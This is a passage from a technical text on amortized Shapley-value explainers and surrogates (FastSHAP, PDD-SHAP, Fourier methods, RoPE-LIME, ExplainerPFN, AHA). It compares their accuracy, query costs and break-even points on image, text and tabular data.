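The correction in step 2 divides any shortfall or excess equally among the d features:

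$$\phi_i^{\text{corrected}} = \phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Big(v(\text{all}) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j}\phi_j\Big)$$

Suppose an early version of the explainer gives schooling 0.35, hours 0.15 and month of birth 0.01. These add up to 0.51 instead of 0.6, so each feature gets another 0.03, making the scores 0.38, 0.18 and 0.04. In step 4, a mask that keeps schooling and hours raises the value by 0.6, but their scores add up to 0.56. The squared difference is 0.0016, and step 5 raises both scores slightly.

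The correction never increases the total squared error between the scores and the Shapley values. In this example, it reduces that error from 0.0051 to 0.0024. Individual scores can still get worse, as the one for month of birth did. Without the correction, the loss doesn't make the scores add up to the right total, because the random masks never include the full mask.

The correction is most useful during training. On the census data, the average distance from the true Shapley values was 0.050 without it, 0.041 when Jethani and colleagues applied it only to the finished explainer's scores, and 0.023 when they also applied it in training. They left it out for images, so the scores in their image tests don't necessarily add up. Applying it to a new input requires the value of the full mask, which users often already have from running the target to get the prediction. It also requires the value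 of the empty mask, which is the same for every input when the filling values are fixed.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the explainer returns exact Shapley values for every input. Even then, the loss stays above zero if features interact. In the census example, its minimum is the misfit of 0.0067 from the previous section. The size of the loss therefore doesn't show how accurate the explainer is.

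FastSHAP can train on only 32 masks of a news article at a time because it draws new masks each time it returns to the article and also learns from similar articles. KernelSHAP couldn't calculate 60 separate scores from 32 masks of one article. On the news, census and bankruptcy datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 evaluations per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, while permutation sampling in both directions needed 200 to 500.

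Covert and colleagues found that FastSHAP and stochastic amortization were about equally accurate on photographs for the same amount of computation. They raise the theoretical concern that a near-minimal FastSHAP loss guarantees less about the accuracy of the scores as the number of features grows. This didn't put FastSHAP at a clear disadvantage with 196 patches.

FastSHAP never needs a gradient from the target model. To adjust the explainer's weights, it needs the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which for one mask is

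$$-2\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)\sum_{i \in S}\nabla_\theta\,\phi_i$$

The values v(S) and v(∅) don't depend on θ, so the only derivatives in the formula are those of the explainer's own scores. The correction also uses the target's outputs as constants, so it adds no derivatives of the target. The explainer must be differentiable, but the target can be anything that returns a score. Jethani and colleagues used boosted decision trees as the targets for the census and bankruptcy data.

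Training directly on the target can take many queries, because the masks change on every pass through the data. With 10,000 training inputs, 32 masks per input and 50 passes, training takes 16 million evaluations, even if each mask needs only one. Reusing the same 32 masks for each input would reduce this to 320,000, but the explainer might overfit to those masks.

The target also has to be available throughout training, which caused difficulties when Yang and colleagues tried FastSHAP on text. Keeping two language models in memory left room for only one text and 32 masks at a time. Training was unstable and took three days on one A100 processor, and the resulting rankings correlated at only 0.18 and 0.23 with those from 25 orders. Yang and colleagues blame the small number of masks, and treat the result as equivalent to learning from 32-mask KernelSHAP scores. But the loss has the same minimum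 regardless of how many masks each step uses, so a likelier cause is that updating the weights after every text made the steps too erratic. Training on precomputed attributions avoids the memory problem because the target is no longer needed once training starts.

### The surrogate, and what it changes

FastSHAP usually avoids nearly all of these queries by first training a surrogate model to predict the target's output when some features are missing. The surrogate then supplies the value of every mask when training the explainer.

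Jethani and colleagues train the surrogate by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,S}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,p_\beta(\,\cdot \mid x_S)\big)\Big]$$

where f(x) is the target's list of class probabilities, p_β is the surrogate's, and x_S is the input with only the features in S visible. A special value that never occurs in the data marks the missing features. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

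The mask is applied only to the surrogate's input. The loss uses the target's output for the complete input, f(x), which is the same for every mask. A user can therefore query the target once for each training input, store the outputs, and train the surrogate with as many masks as needed. For 10,000 training inputs this takes 10,000 target queries, compared with 16 million for training FastSHAP on the target directly. The queries contain no masked inputs, so they look like ordinary use to the provider.

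This saving comes from the surrogate and doesn't depend on FastSHAP. The surrogate could also produce the attributions that the other methods use as training labels. KernelSHAP can run on it without querying the target again, and Jethani and colleagues include this version in their image tests.

The surrogate changes what the scores explain. Suppose three people in the training data have the same schooling and weekly hours, but the target gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 because they differ in other ways. When the mask leaves only schooling and hours visible, the surrogate receives the same input for all three, so it must produce the same output for each. The loss is lowest when that output is the average, 0.8. In general, a perfectly trained surrogate reproduces the conditional value function.

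A feature that the target doesn't use can therefore get a nonzero score, like body mass index in the mortality model. Suppose the census data also has a column for monthly hours, which is always an exact multiple of weekly hours and which the target doesn't use. If removed features take fixed values, monthly hours scores 0 and weekly hours still scores 0.2. A surrogate can infer either column from the other. If the surrogate's values otherwise match those in the original example, weekly and monthly hours each score about 0.08, and schooling rises from 0.4 to 0.43.

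A surrogate trained this way also can't show how the target handles incomplete or unusual inputs, because it was never trained on the target's outputs for them. Finding out what a model does when a contract is missing a clause requires querying the model without that clause, or using training data in which some contracts lack it.

The scores explain the surrogate, so its mistakes carry over into them, and using more masks doesn't fix this. With the correction, the scores add up to the difference between the surrogate's outputs for the full and empty masks. As a basic check that needs no further queries, users can hold back some of the stored target outputs and compare them with the surrogate's outputs for the same complete inputs. This doesn't check the surrogate's outputs for partial inputs, which are harder to get right for unusual people because the data contains few others like them.

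A surrogate can learn values between 0 and 1 even when the target returns only labels. If the target reports "high earner" or "low earner", the surrogate learns the proportion of people with the same visible features whom the target labels high earners. Masking features in the earlier label-only census example, by contrast, gave only ones and zeros. The value for the complete record is still 1 or 0, however, so the scores don't show how close the person was to the threshold.

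FastSHAP doesn't need a surrogate. On a bank-marketing dataset, Jethani and colleagues trained it with a surrogate, with fixed filling values and with averages over background data. In all three cases, the query-based methods needed at least 200 evaluations per input to match its accuracy. A user who wants to explain the target's response to filled-in inputs can therefore still train an explainer, but has to make the extra queries.

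### Networks that select features

L2X and INVASE also train a network to explain inputs in one pass, but they return a set of important features instead of a score for each. For the census record, they might return schooling and weekly hours, without showing how much more one matters than the other or whether either raised the probability.

Some of these methods produce numbers between 0 and 1, but Covert and colleagues still classify them as selectors because the numbers are mainly a device for training. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so the methods replace it with a continuous approximation. The gradient then passes through the chosen features to a model that makes predictions from them. If the target is closed, that model has to be a separate one trained on the target's outputs.

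### What each method requires

All the methods need inputs like those the explainer will explain. Only CXPlain also needs the correct answers. Someone who doesn't have them could use the target's predicted class instead, but the shares would then describe support for the prediction, whether or not it was right.

The table gives the number of target evaluations for N training inputs with d features, assuming one evaluation per mask.

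| Method | Target evaluations for training | Training inputs in published tests | Output | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXPlain | N(d + 1) | 60,000 short messages | Shares of importance, without signs | Scores for masked inputs |
| Text explainer of Yang and colleagues | N(25d + 1) for texts of d tokens | 20,000 reviews, though about 5,000 gave good results | A signed score per token | Scores for masked inputs |
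| Stochastic amortization | N × masks per label, with 512 or more in the image test | 250 to 10,000 photographs | A signed score per feature | Scores for masked inputs |
| FastSHAP without a surrogate | About N × 32 to 64 masks × passes through the data | Not reported separately | A signed score per feature and class | Scores for masked inputs, throughout training |
| FastSHAP with a surrogate | N | 9,469 photographs | A signed score per feature and class | Scores for complete inputs |

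FastSHAP can work with less data than the table suggests. Trained on a quarter of the photographs (about 2,400), it did better than most of the other methods Jethani and colleagues tested, and with a tenth it remained competitive.

None of the methods in the table requires gradients or weights, but researchers often use more access than they need. Covert and colleagues initialised the explainer with the target classifier's weights, which made training faster and more stable. Starting from a network pretrained on public data can have a similar benefit. Yang and colleagues started from the public version of BERT, and Jethani and colleagues started their image explainers from a network pretrained on ImageNet. For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues used small networks with two or three layers, which shared no weights with the decision trees they explained. However, an explainer that takes a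 language model's attention weights as input does need access to the model's internals.

Covert and colleagues also used the weights to retrain the classifier on randomly masked photographs, so that it would give sensible outputs when patches were missing. This changes the model being explained. A developer who does this before release can then explain the model that users will get. If the original classifier is already in use, the scores describe the retrained version, and the developer should check that the two agree on complete photographs. A customer who can't retrain the model has to choose a rule for filling in missing patches or train a surrogate.

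## Using a stand-in when the model is costly or closed

A stand-in is a model that takes the target's place when computing attributions, as FastSHAP's surrogate does. Other stand-ins work without training an explainer for each target. One is a copy of the target whose formula is simple enough to calculate its Shapley values directly. Another is a smaller open language model that scores a closed model's answer. A third is a network pretrained on artificial data, which estimates attributions from a table of past predictions without querying the target.

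All of these methods save queries, but their scores may be wrong for the target model. Whether a particular difference in scores counts as an error depends partly on the value function.

### Two features that are always equal

Suppose an employer's records have two yes-or-no columns for whether an applicant has a degree, one from the application form and one from a background check. The columns always agree, and half the applicants have a degree. Model A outputs 1 if the form column is "yes", and model B outputs 1 if the background-check column is "yes"; each ignores the other column. The two models give identical outputs for every applicant on record, so no amount of recorded data can show which one the employer uses. A single query with "yes" in one column and "no" in the other would distinguish them.

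The table gives the Shapley values for an applicant with a degree.

| Value function | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of "no" in both columns | Form 1, check 0 | Form 0, check 1 |
| Marginal | Form 0.5, check 0 | Form 0, check 0.5 |
| Conditional | Form 0.25, check 0.25 | Form 0.25, check 0.25 |

If a stand-in returns the same scores for both models, those scores must be wrong for at least one of them under the baseline or marginal value function. Under the conditional value function, both models have the same correct scores because each column determines the other. Whichever column is added first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each column comes first in half of the orders, so its score is 0.25.

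Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, criticise conditional scores because they can credit two correlated features equally when the model uses only one. Their alternative, ManifoldShap, fills gaps much as the marginal rule does but leaves out unrealistic records. This reduces the effect of ordinary correlations, but it can't distinguish Models A and B, because they agree on every realistic record.

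Developers often want to know which column the model uses. If the background-check system failed and reported "no" for everyone, Model B would reject every applicant, while Model A's decisions would not change. A developer could foresee this only from the baseline and marginal scores. But these scores depend on the model's outputs for records that never occur, and a dishonest developer can exploit that. Taufiq and colleagues cite earlier work in which models relied entirely on a sensitive feature such as race for real people, but behaved differently on unrealistic records, so that the feature received no credit.

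As with the mortality model, the right value function depends on the use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that different value functions worked better for credit risk and for biological discovery.

### Copies with a simple formula

Gevaert and Saeys (2022), in *PDD-SHAP*, build a copy of the target by adding up small functions that each depend on only a few features:

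$$f(x) \approx f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

A feature's Shapley value is then the value of its own function, plus half the value of each pair's function it belongs to, a third for each group of three, and so on. The shares are equal because a group's function contributes only once all its features are present, and each of them is equally likely to arrive last. PolySHAP also divides interactions equally but fits them for one input at a time, whereas PDD-SHAP's functions cover every input, so an explanation needs no further queries after training.

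The training procedure has four steps:

1. Choose N background rows and the largest group size, k.
2. For each group of up to k features and each row, keep the row's values for that group, take the other values from each of the N rows in turn, and average the target's outputs.
3. Subtract the part of this average that the functions for smaller groups already explain.
4. Train a small model, such as a regression tree, to predict the remainder from the group's features.

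Step 2 takes N² evaluations per group, or 10,000 with the 100 rows that Gevaert and Saeys used. The 12-feature census classifier has 78 groups of one or two features, so copying it would take about 780,000 evaluations. Including groups of three raises this to nearly 3 million. At the earlier hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per evaluation, the copy without groups of three would cost $780 before it produced any explanations. The method therefore suits people who can run the target cheaply and need many explanations.

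The published timings include training. On a housing dataset with 10 columns, PDD-SHAP with pairs took 1.65 seconds to train and then explain 1,000 houses. The fastest sampling method took 68 seconds, and KernelSHAP took 239 seconds. The advantage disappeared on a superconductor dataset with 82 columns, where training PDD-SHAP with pairs took 120 seconds and permutation sampling finished all 1,000 explanations in 97 seconds.

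With two-feature functions, the scores closely matched those from a sampling method on most of the five datasets, with an R² close to 0.9 or higher. On the abalone data, the match kept improving as the functions included more than two features, so two-feature functions were too simple for that model.

A Fourier representation is another way to write the copy. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, use it for models whose features are all 0 or 1, which means dividing numerical columns into ranges first. Each term in the sum covers a group of features. It equals +1 if an even number of them are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. Model A needs only two terms, a constant and one for the form column:

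$$f(x) = 0.5 - 0.5\,(-1)^{x_{\text{form}}}$$

A model with n features could need 2^n terms, but many models can be approximated closely with far fewer. Neural networks tend to learn functions dominated by terms that involve few features. A set of T decision trees of depth d needs on the order of T × 4^d terms, so 100 trees of depth four need around 25,600, however many features the data has. Gorji and colleagues find the important terms of a black-box model by querying it on inputs they choose. They build a copy from those terms and compute its exact Shapley values with a formula that involves no masks. Keeping more terms makes the copy more accurate but slower. Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, also do a one-time computation so that later explanations of biological sequence models take little extra work.

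PDD-SHAP and the Fourier method of Gorji and colleagues can both distinguish Model A from Model B. PDD-SHAP combines values from different rows, so it runs the target model on an applicant with "yes" on the form and "no" on the check. It then correctly gives Model A's form column 0.5 and its check column 0. The Fourier method can query the same kind of record. Both methods are designed to estimate marginal scores, which require these unrealistic records.

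Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, extends the approach to features with more than two values. Morales tested it on a neural network that predicts strokes, with test patients in eight age groups. KernelSHAP took between 475 and about 625 seconds per group, while the Fourier method took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

This comparison leaves out the time needed to build the copy. Morales attributes the speed to an expansion computed beforehand, and the timings cover only the step that turns this expansion into scores. To choose the expansion's terms, the method first needs the target model's predictions for about 3,400 training patients. It then compares single features, pairs and groups of three with those predictions, keeping up to 4,000 pairs and 2,000 groups of three. Morales doesn't report how long this took. KernelSHAP needed about 74 minutes for all eight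 groups, so the copy saved time overall if building it took less than that. The paper also describes the saving as roughly eight orders of magnitude, but its timings give a factor of 180,000 to 450,000, which is between five and six orders of magnitude.

Morales's way of choosing terms would also fail on the degree example. It selects the terms that correlate best with the target's predictions for real training records. The form and check columns are identical in those records, so their terms correlate equally with any model's predictions. This matters because the method assumes independent features and aims for marginal scores. Someone with query access could avoid this by sampling each column independently, running the target on the resulting records and estimating the terms from those outputs.

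### Scoring a closed model's answer with an open one

Many closed language models don't let users score an answer they supply, but open models do. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) calls the closed model once to get its answer, then uses a smaller open model to measure how likely that answer is under masked versions of the prompt. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and Qwen-8B scored them on a single graphics processor.

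The rest of the method applies LIME to the changes in Qwen's score. It measures how similar a masked prompt is to the original by comparing their tokens using rotary position embeddings (the "RoPE" in the name), which represent a token's position as a rotation. It then rescales the absolute values of LIME's coefficients to sum to one, so the scores don't show whether a passage made the answer more or less likely.

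Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier method that gets a new answer from the closed model for every masked prompt. They used 50 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with 60 masks for each. gSMILE therefore needs 3,000 calls to the closed model for the masked prompts alone. RoPE-LIME needs 50 calls in total, one per question, because it runs the masked prompts through Qwen instead.

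The reference for each question was a list of the five most influential words, chosen by hand:

| Measure | gSMILE, using GPT-4o-mini | RoPE-LIME, using Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, overlap with the chosen words | 0.368 | 0.508 |
| AUROC, where random scores average 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.563 |

RoPE-LIME did better on both measures, though its AUROC was only a little better than chance.

In a second test, Picov and Goru used Qwen to compare two ways of masking on HotpotQA, a set of questions with labels for the sentences needed to answer them. On examples with 9 to 11 sentences, removing several sentences at a time gave an F1 of 0.455, compared with 0.272 for removing one at a time. This probably overstates the benefit, because they tried several settings and reported the best one for each length, choosing and measuring it on the same examples. By their formula, the best setting for 11 sentences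 also takes about 21 masks, while removing each sentence once takes 11.

Neither test shows that the scores describe GPT-4o-mini. The reference labels mark the words or sentences people considered important, and GPT-4o-mini may have relied on others. A more direct test would use the small model as a stand-in for a large open model, then compare the attribution scores from the two models.

A similar case to the degree example can arise in text. Suppose a contract gives the delivery date in both clause 4 and an appendix. The closed model takes the date from clause 4 and the open model from the appendix, so both answer correctly. Deleting clause 4 would change the closed model's answer, but RoPE-LIME would credit the appendix. This is an error because deleting text works like a baseline value function. A conditional value function would replace the deleted text with text that fits the rest of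 the contract, including the same date, and would credit both places equally for either model.

That example also assumes that the two models give the same outputs for complete prompts. Nobody trained Qwen-8B to imitate GPT-4o-mini, so its outputs might have been different, and then even conditional scores could differ. Liao and colleagues got mixed results when they compared open-weight models with GPT-4o, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

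Users can check the probability that the open model assigns to the answer given the complete prompt. If it is very low, the scores describe small changes in the probability of an answer that the open model would almost never give.

### Attributions without any queries

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates attributions when the user can't query the target at all. It takes a table of inputs with the target's recorded prediction for each row, including the row being explained, but doesn't need the correct answers or any existing attributions. The abstract refers to using "only the input data distribution", but the method also needs the predictions, so somebody must have run the target and kept its outputs. An auditor with a log of decisions might have such a table, but a single rejected applicant would not.

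ExplainerPFN builds on TabPFN, a network that reads a whole table as context and makes predictions for it without retraining. Fonseca and Stoyanovich trained ExplainerPFN on hundreds of thousands of artificial tables. For each table, they generated data from a random network of causes and effects, trained a small neural network on it, and computed the neural network's Shapley values. ExplainerPFN learned to predict these values from the neural network's inputs and predictions. For a new table, it predicts a range of possible scores for each feature and takes their average. A final correction makes each row's scores add up to the difference between its prediction and the baseline.

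Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested ExplainerPFN on 11 public datasets, with a random forest and a neural network as targets. They compared it with explainers that had seen between 2 and 10 correct attributions from the target. The table gives the median correlation with exact SHAP values, calculated from the published results, for ExplainerPFN and for the explainers based on TabPFN.

| Explainer | Random forest | Neural network |
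|---|---|---|
| ExplainerPFN, no reference attributions | 0.443 | 0.463 |
| TabPFN, 2 reference attributions | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| TabPFN, 4 reference attributions | 0.405 | 0.282 |
| TabPFN, 10 reference attributions | 0.517 | 0.538 |

The paper's claim that ExplainerPFN is competitive with these explainers is fair for the ones given four attributions. Beating those given two is weak evidence of accuracy, because none of them had a correlation above 0.413 on any dataset, although Fonseca and Stoyanovich say that two attributions can be enough for high accuracy. Given ten attributions, TabPFN did better than ExplainerPFN on 7 of the 11 datasets for the random forest and 8 for the neural network. Computing a few attributions is therefore worth considering for anyone who can query the target. Computing ten exactly for the 12-feature census classifier takes 40,960 evaluations with a fixed baseline.

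ExplainerPFN's accuracy varied widely. With the random forest, the correlation was 0.897 on a dataset about forged banknotes but below 0.2 on three others. The correlation tends to fall as the number of features grows, and all the datasets had fewer than 15. ExplainerPFN predicts whether a feature raises or lowers the output better than it predicts the size of the effect. In a test on health-insurance data, it got the direction of age's effect right but exaggerated its size.

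In the degree example, ExplainerPFN receives the same table for Models A and B, so it must return the same scores for both. If it assigned the two models equal probability, averaging their marginal scores would give 0.25 for each column. These are the correct conditional scores, but they differ from each model's marginal scores by 0.25 in each column. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that the recorded data can't determine a particular model's attributions. They aim for scores that are "true to the data", an average over the models that might have produced the predictions.

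Such an average doesn't always match the conditional Shapley values. If the two columns differed for a few applicants, the recorded predictions would show that Model A follows the form. Conditional scores would still give the check some credit because it usually predicts the form's value. ExplainerPFN might give the check almost none, since it appears to have learned from marginal scores. Someone who needs conditional scores would do better to train a surrogate on the same table, which also takes no new queries.

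Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend ExplainerPFN mainly for deciding which cases to investigate further, and advise confirming important findings with access to the model. They also warn that a company could present ExplainerPFN's approximate scores as evidence of fairness. An employer could do this with Model B if the background check were unreliable for some group of applicants, because the scores would understate by half how much the model relies on the check.

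## Working out when training an explainer pays for itself

An explainer costs a lot to train and very little to use, while querying costs nothing in advance and the same amount for every explanation. Suppose training costs T, each explanation from the trained explainer costs a, and each explanation by querying costs q. For n explanations, the totals are T + na and nq. They are equal at the break-even number:

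$$n^* = \frac{T}{q-a}$$

Training an explainer uses fewer resources than querying only above the break-even number of explanations. If the explainer uses as much per explanation as querying does, training never saves anything. The resources used for training, for each explanation from the explainer and for each explanation by querying must all be measured in the same unit, such as minutes, target queries or dollars. Changing the unit can change the break-even number from thousands of explanations to a handful.

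### Computing time

Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP and several other methods on a single V100 processor in 2021. Training FastSHAP took 693.57 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 146.49 minutes on Imagenette. The table gives each method's time for explaining 1,000 images, with break-even numbers calculated from those times.

| Method | Access to the target | CIFAR-10, minutes | CIFAR-10, break-even | Imagenette, minutes | Imagenette, break-even |
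|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | Outputs | 0.04 | | 0.04 | |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | 453.69 | 1,529 | 1,089.50 | 135 |
| DeepSHAP | Whole network | 5.39 | 130,000 | 6.01 | 25,000 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.91 | 800,000 | 0.92 | 170,000 |
| GradCAM | Gradients and activations | 0.38 | 2 million | 0.30 | 560,000 |

For KernelSHAP on CIFAR-10, the break-even point is 693.57 ÷ (0.45369 − 0.00004), or 1,529 images. GradCAM, which weights a network's internal activations by their gradients, is so fast that FastSHAP saves only about 20 milliseconds per image. At that rate, it takes two million images to make up for the training time, so someone with gradient access needs a reason other than speed to train an explainer.

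The break-even number against KernelSHAP is 11 times higher on CIFAR-10 than on Imagenette. Part of the reason is that training took almost five times as long on CIFAR-10, which has about five times as many training images. The rest of the gap arises because KernelSHAP was 2.4 times faster on CIFAR-10. That difference is harder to explain, since both tests used the same type of network, image size and default settings.

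KernelSHAP's speed depended on the time per evaluation as well as the number of evaluations. At 2,440 evaluations per image, the CIFAR-10 time works out to 11 milliseconds per evaluation. If faster software cut this to one millisecond and the training time stayed the same, the break-even number would rise from 1,529 to about 17,000. Timing ten explanations on your own hardware gives a better value of q than any published table.

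The break-even numbers also depend on whether the training time includes the surrogate. Jethani and colleagues describe the times as covering "the surrogate and/or explainer models", which is ambiguous. They also timed KernelSHAP-S, which runs KernelSHAP on the surrogate, so only the surrogate needs training. Training it took 362.03 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 73.22 on Imagenette. FastSHAP's training times are about twice as long, which suggests that they include both models. If they excluded the surrogate, the break-even numbers would be 2,327 for CIFAR-10 and 202 for Imagenette.

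KernelSHAP-S is a fairer comparison because it uses the same value function as FastSHAP, whereas the ordinary KernelSHAP in the table fills removed patches with zeros. KernelSHAP-S took 460.10 minutes per 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 586.12 on Imagenette. If the surrogate is already trained, training the explainer saves time overall after about 720 images on CIFAR-10 and 125 on Imagenette.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) publish break-even numbers for their own image explainer, AHA, in *Learn to Rank*. They use the target's gradients to train it to rank regions so that removing the top ones quickly lowers the target's output and restoring them quickly raises it. Training took about 4.5 hours on four processors, after which each explanation took 0.016 seconds.

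| Alternative | Seconds per image | Published break-even | Break-even in processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.645 | 1,190 | 4,800 |
| TIS | 1.167 | 14,070 | 56,000 |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 19,190 | 77,000 |

The published numbers use the 4.5 hours that training took on four processors, whereas the other methods were timed on one. The last column counts training as 18 processor-hours instead, and is approximate because the two tests used different types of processor. The published numbers suit someone who has four processors and would use only one of them for querying, while the last column is better for someone who rents processors by the hour.

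AHA has no break-even number against the gradient methods GradCAM and LeGrad, which took 0.014 and 0.006 seconds per image in these tests. Someone might still train AHA to get better explanations. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score measures how well a ranking finds the regions that affect the output, and AHA scored 0.47, compared with 0.21 for GradCAM and 0.40 for LeGrad. However, AHA is trained to optimise approximations of those two scores, so this measure favours it.

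### Target queries

With a surrogate, FastSHAP queries the target model once per training image. On Imagenette, this takes 9,469 queries, about as many as four KernelSHAP explanations at 2,440 evaluations each. Querying the 1,963 validation images as well brings the total to the equivalent of just under five explanations. On CIFAR-10, the 50,000 training images take about as many queries as 21 explanations, whereas the break-even point in computing time is 1,529 explanations.

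The two answers differ because most of the training computation doesn't involve the target. The surrogate and the explainer process each training image many times, which takes hours of computing but no target queries. KernelSHAP runs the target for every mask, so it needs many queries and a lot of computing time.

Using less training data lowers the number further. Using a quarter of the Imagenette images, which was enough for good results, takes 2,367 queries, slightly fewer than one KernelSHAP explanation needs.

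Suppose a customer of a closed image classifier needs 50 explanations. Going by the CIFAR-10 times, training the surrogate and running KernelSHAP on it would take 385 minutes, while training the explainer as well would take 694 minutes. Both approaches use the same number of target queries, so the customer should train only the surrogate and run KernelSHAP on it.

Without a surrogate, the 16 million evaluations in the earlier FastSHAP example would be enough for about 6,600 KernelSHAP explanations. An explainer that learns from precomputed attributions breaks even when it has explained as many inputs as there are in its training set, if each training label takes as many evaluations as an ordinary explanation.

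Users who pay for both queries and computing can add the two costs in dollars. At the earlier hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per evaluation, KernelSHAP costs $2.44 per image. If a processor costs $2 an hour, training FastSHAP on CIFAR-10 costs $50 for queries and $23 for computing. Training then breaks even at 30 images on CIFAR-10 and at six on Imagenette.

### Equal accuracy

A break-even number is meaningful only if both methods give equally accurate scores. So q should be the number of queries needed to match the explainer's accuracy, which may be more or fewer than a method uses at its default settings.

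The image comparisons above don't meet this condition. Jethani and colleagues removed the regions each method ranked highest, or kept only those regions, and measured how often a separate evaluation model agreed with the target's original label. On CIFAR-10, average agreement was 0.42 after removing FastSHAP's top regions and 0.64 after removing KernelSHAP's, so FastSHAP did better on this test. When they kept only the top regions, the two methods tied at 0.78, while KernelSHAP-S reached 0.86. Neither test measures the distance from the true Shapley values, which required too much computation for images.

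They could measure that distance on tabular data. The table adds two methods to the earlier figures for matching FastSHAP on the news, census and bankruptcy datasets.

| Method | Evaluations to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired masks | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling, one direction | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling, both directions | 200–500 |

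Replacing unpaired KernelSHAP with two-way permutation sampling cuts the number of queries by a factor of four to six, which raises the number of explanations needed for training to break even by the same factor. Comparing a trained explainer only with unpaired KernelSHAP therefore greatly overstates the benefit of training.

In these tests, the surrogate supplied the value of each mask, so the evaluations in the table aren't target queries. In the bank-marketing test with fixed filling values, each evaluation runs the target, and matching FastSHAP took between 200 and nearly 1,000 evaluations, depending on the method. If training directly on the target takes 16 million evaluations, as in the example above, it saves target queries only after 16,000 to 80,000 explanations.

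Computing exact Shapley values for the 12-feature census classifier with fixed filling values takes 4,096 evaluations per person, only two to three and a half times as many as KernelSHAP needed to match FastSHAP's approximate scores. At a thousand evaluations a second, that is about four seconds, and the result has no sampling or training error to check for.

How soon an explainer breaks even can depend heavily on the method it is compared with. Yang and colleagues trained an explainer on 20,000 restaurant reviews, and labelling them would take about 50 million evaluations if each review had 100 tokens. The explainer's accuracy fell between that of KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks and with 8,000, so against KernelSHAP it breaks even after 6,250 to 25,000 reviews. Its accuracy also fell between that of permutation sampling with two orders and with five, which takes only 201 to 501 evaluations per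 review, so against permutation sampling it breaks even after about 100,000 to 250,000 reviews.

If users need more accuracy than the explainer can provide, the explainer has no break-even number. Using it as a starting point for further queries adds those queries to *a* and raises the break-even number. Schinagl and colleagues optionally refine AHA for each image with three gradient steps. This improves its scores but raises the time per image from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds, so the published break-even number against TIS rises from about 14,000 to 26,000.

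### Spending part of a fixed budget on training

Someone with a fixed set of images to explain can use most of the budget to compute rough attributions for them, then train an explainer on the results. Covert and colleagues tested whether this gives better scores than using the whole budget for queries.

KernelSHAP used 2,440 masks per image in the first option and 2,257 in the second. The difference of 183 masks left enough computation for up to 50 passes through the training data. Each pass takes as much computation as 3.65 evaluations of the classifier per image, because the explainer takes about a fifth more computation to run than the classifier and each training step takes about three times the computation of a forward pass. Fifty passes therefore take as much computation as 182.5 evaluations per image.

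The explainer's scores had a lower error at every dataset size tested, from 250 images to 10,000, and its advantage grew with the number of images. The smallest set is well below the break-even point of 1,529 images calculated earlier. This is possible because the training budget here grows with the number of images, staying at about 7% of the total, instead of being fixed. Even a small improvement in accuracy can therefore justify the training.

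The formula for total computation leaves out the validation labels, which used as many masks per image as the training labels. Labelling all 1,962 validation images with 2,257 masks each would take 4.4 million evaluations, compared with a total of 610,000 for querying 250 images. These labels would add about a fifth to the total for the largest sets, but someone with only a few hundred images would have to use a much smaller validation set or count the labels as explanations they needed anyway.

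The 183 masks also account for only one training run. Trying five learning rates, with 50 passes each, would bring training to about 910 evaluations per image. Covert and colleagues started the explainer from the target's weights, and a customer who can't do that might also need more training.

Training the explainer could also take fewer queries. If an explainer trained on 512-mask labels is as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 masks, the low end of the range given earlier, labelling the 9,469 training images takes as many queries as 485 of those KernelSHAP explanations. Labelling the validation images as well raises this to 585.

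### Model updates

When the target model is updated, the count of explanations needed to offset training starts again from zero, because the surrogate and the training labels are based on the old version. Whether training is worthwhile therefore depends on the number of explanations between updates, not the total over the life of the system.

Suppose a service explains 100 images a day, with the CIFAR-10 times from the first table. FastSHAP's total time, including training, falls below KernelSHAP's on the sixteenth day. If the developer updates the classifier every 30 days, each version needs 3,000 explanations, which would take 1,361 minutes with KernelSHAP and 694 with FastSHAP. If the updates are weekly, each version needs only 700 explanations, which would take 318 minutes with KernelSHAP and still 694 with FastSHAP.

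Even weekly retraining uses fewer queries than KernelSHAP, which needs 1.7 million to explain 700 images, while training a new surrogate takes 50,000. But customers of a closed model may not know when to retrain.

An explainer trained before a small model update can miss what the update changed. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA to explain an image classifier, then fine-tuned the classifier on photographs in which every picture labelled "sunglasses" had a small white circle. The new version recognised every sunglasses image that had the circle, but the old explainer still highlighted the features that normally identify sunglasses. Refining it on each image with the new classifier's gradients gradually moved the highlighted area to the circle.

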